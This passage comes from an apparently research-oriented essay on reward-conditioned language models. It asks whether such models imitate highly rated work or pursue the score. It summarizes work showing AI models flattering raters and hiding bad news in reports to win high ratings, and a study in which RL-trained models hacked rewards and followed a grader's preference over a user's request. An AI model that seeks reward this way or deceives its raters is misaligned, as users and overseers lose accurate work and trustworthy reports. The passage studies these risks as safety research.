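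When the records show bad news, a high rating suggests that the author is good at pleasing managers. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The model might learn to aim for beauty, but it might equally learn to predict a flatterer who wants the rater's approval, and both would earn the same reward.

An exceptional result can also suggest that the author was an AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a brilliant game of chess was most likely played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. When they asked an early GPT-3.5 model for an article on the future of AI, the model ended it by stating that an AI had written it. They fear that a model asked for something far beyond human ability could predict what a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers. Their concern is about much stronger systems, and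 they offer no experiment that shows this happening.

One remedy is to request a lower reward or quality label. With the label "middle", the model in the example hides the delay only 11% of the time, less often than the human authors did. Hubinger and colleagues like reward-conditioned models partly because the operator can choose the exact level of reward. They also warn that a careless operator can make these models more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning by requesting a reward far above any in the data.

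As another remedy, *using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests rating accuracy separately, much as SteerLM does. A request for "accurate: yes, rating: high" would draw on the 8% of reports that admitted the delay and still pleased the manager. But somebody would have to check the reports against the records to assign the accuracy labels, and the developer could then use the same labels to improve RLHF.

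### Whether the model comes to pursue the score

To use a reward label, a model has to learn what the scorer likes, and it might also learn to pursue the score. The commenter described a reward-conditioned model as if it would try to get the requested reward, but Marks insisted that it learns to imitate past attempts that got that reward.

The status report example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose the model can't predict a manager's rating any better than the table allows. A model that imitates highly rated reports will hide the delay 60% of the time. A model that tries to get a high rating will hide it every time, because hiding gives it a 60% chance of a high rating and admitting gives it only 10%. Training favors the imitator, since the other model would fail to predict the 40% of highly rated reports that admit the delay.

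The examples labeled "low" are further evidence against a simple desire for high scores, because a model that always aimed for a high rating would predict those reports badly. These examples don't rule out a model that tries to get whichever rating the label specifies. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model might get that rating in ways that no past author had used.

RLHF doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues the score either. Hubinger and colleagues use the name *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the idea that RLHF leaves the model a predictor and merely builds a condition into it. The view of RLHF with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference supports this idea. On the other hand, RLHF often makes a model settle on a few answers, which the ideal Bayesian update wouldn't do. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail:

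- The model starts by predicting a helpful agent, and gradient descent then discards everything except that agent's ability to optimize.
- The condition is so complicated that the network can more easily store a simple goal and work out during training what earns reward.

Conditional training offers some protection against producing a far-sighted agent. The model still has to predict text from every quality band, so it can't discard its other abilities. The label in the input tells it which quality to produce, so the network doesn't have to store that request. It does have to store what "high" means, which may be the complicated part. The first protection is easy to lose. AlpacaFarm's version of Quark trained only on the top band, and RC-GRPO uses reinforcement learning on top of its reward tokens.

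The closest experiment is on models trained with reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To measure it, the researchers fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that give it one belief about the grader, repeat this with the opposite belief, and compare the resulting behavior. They first checked the method on models whose training targets they knew.

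They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Reward-seeking increased over the run on some coding and alignment tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its rewards also increased reward-seeking on tasks outside that training. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned openly about the grader.

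Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement on a label-conditioned model. *using predictors in corrigible systems* proposed comparing a model's output probabilities with the true ones to see whether the differences favour some goal, but reported no results. For now, only argument supports the claim that conditioning produces an imitator rather than a reward-seeker.

The same method could test this, with one change. A researcher could teach one copy of a label-conditioned model that managers punish bad news, and another copy that they reward candor. Given the label "high", the first copy should hide the delay more often than the second, whether it is imitating or seeking a high rating, so that result alone would do little to distinguish the two. Given the label "low", the first copy should disclose the delay more often if it is imitating, because disclosure now earns a bad rating. If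 it seeks high ratings regardless of the label, it would still hide the delay.
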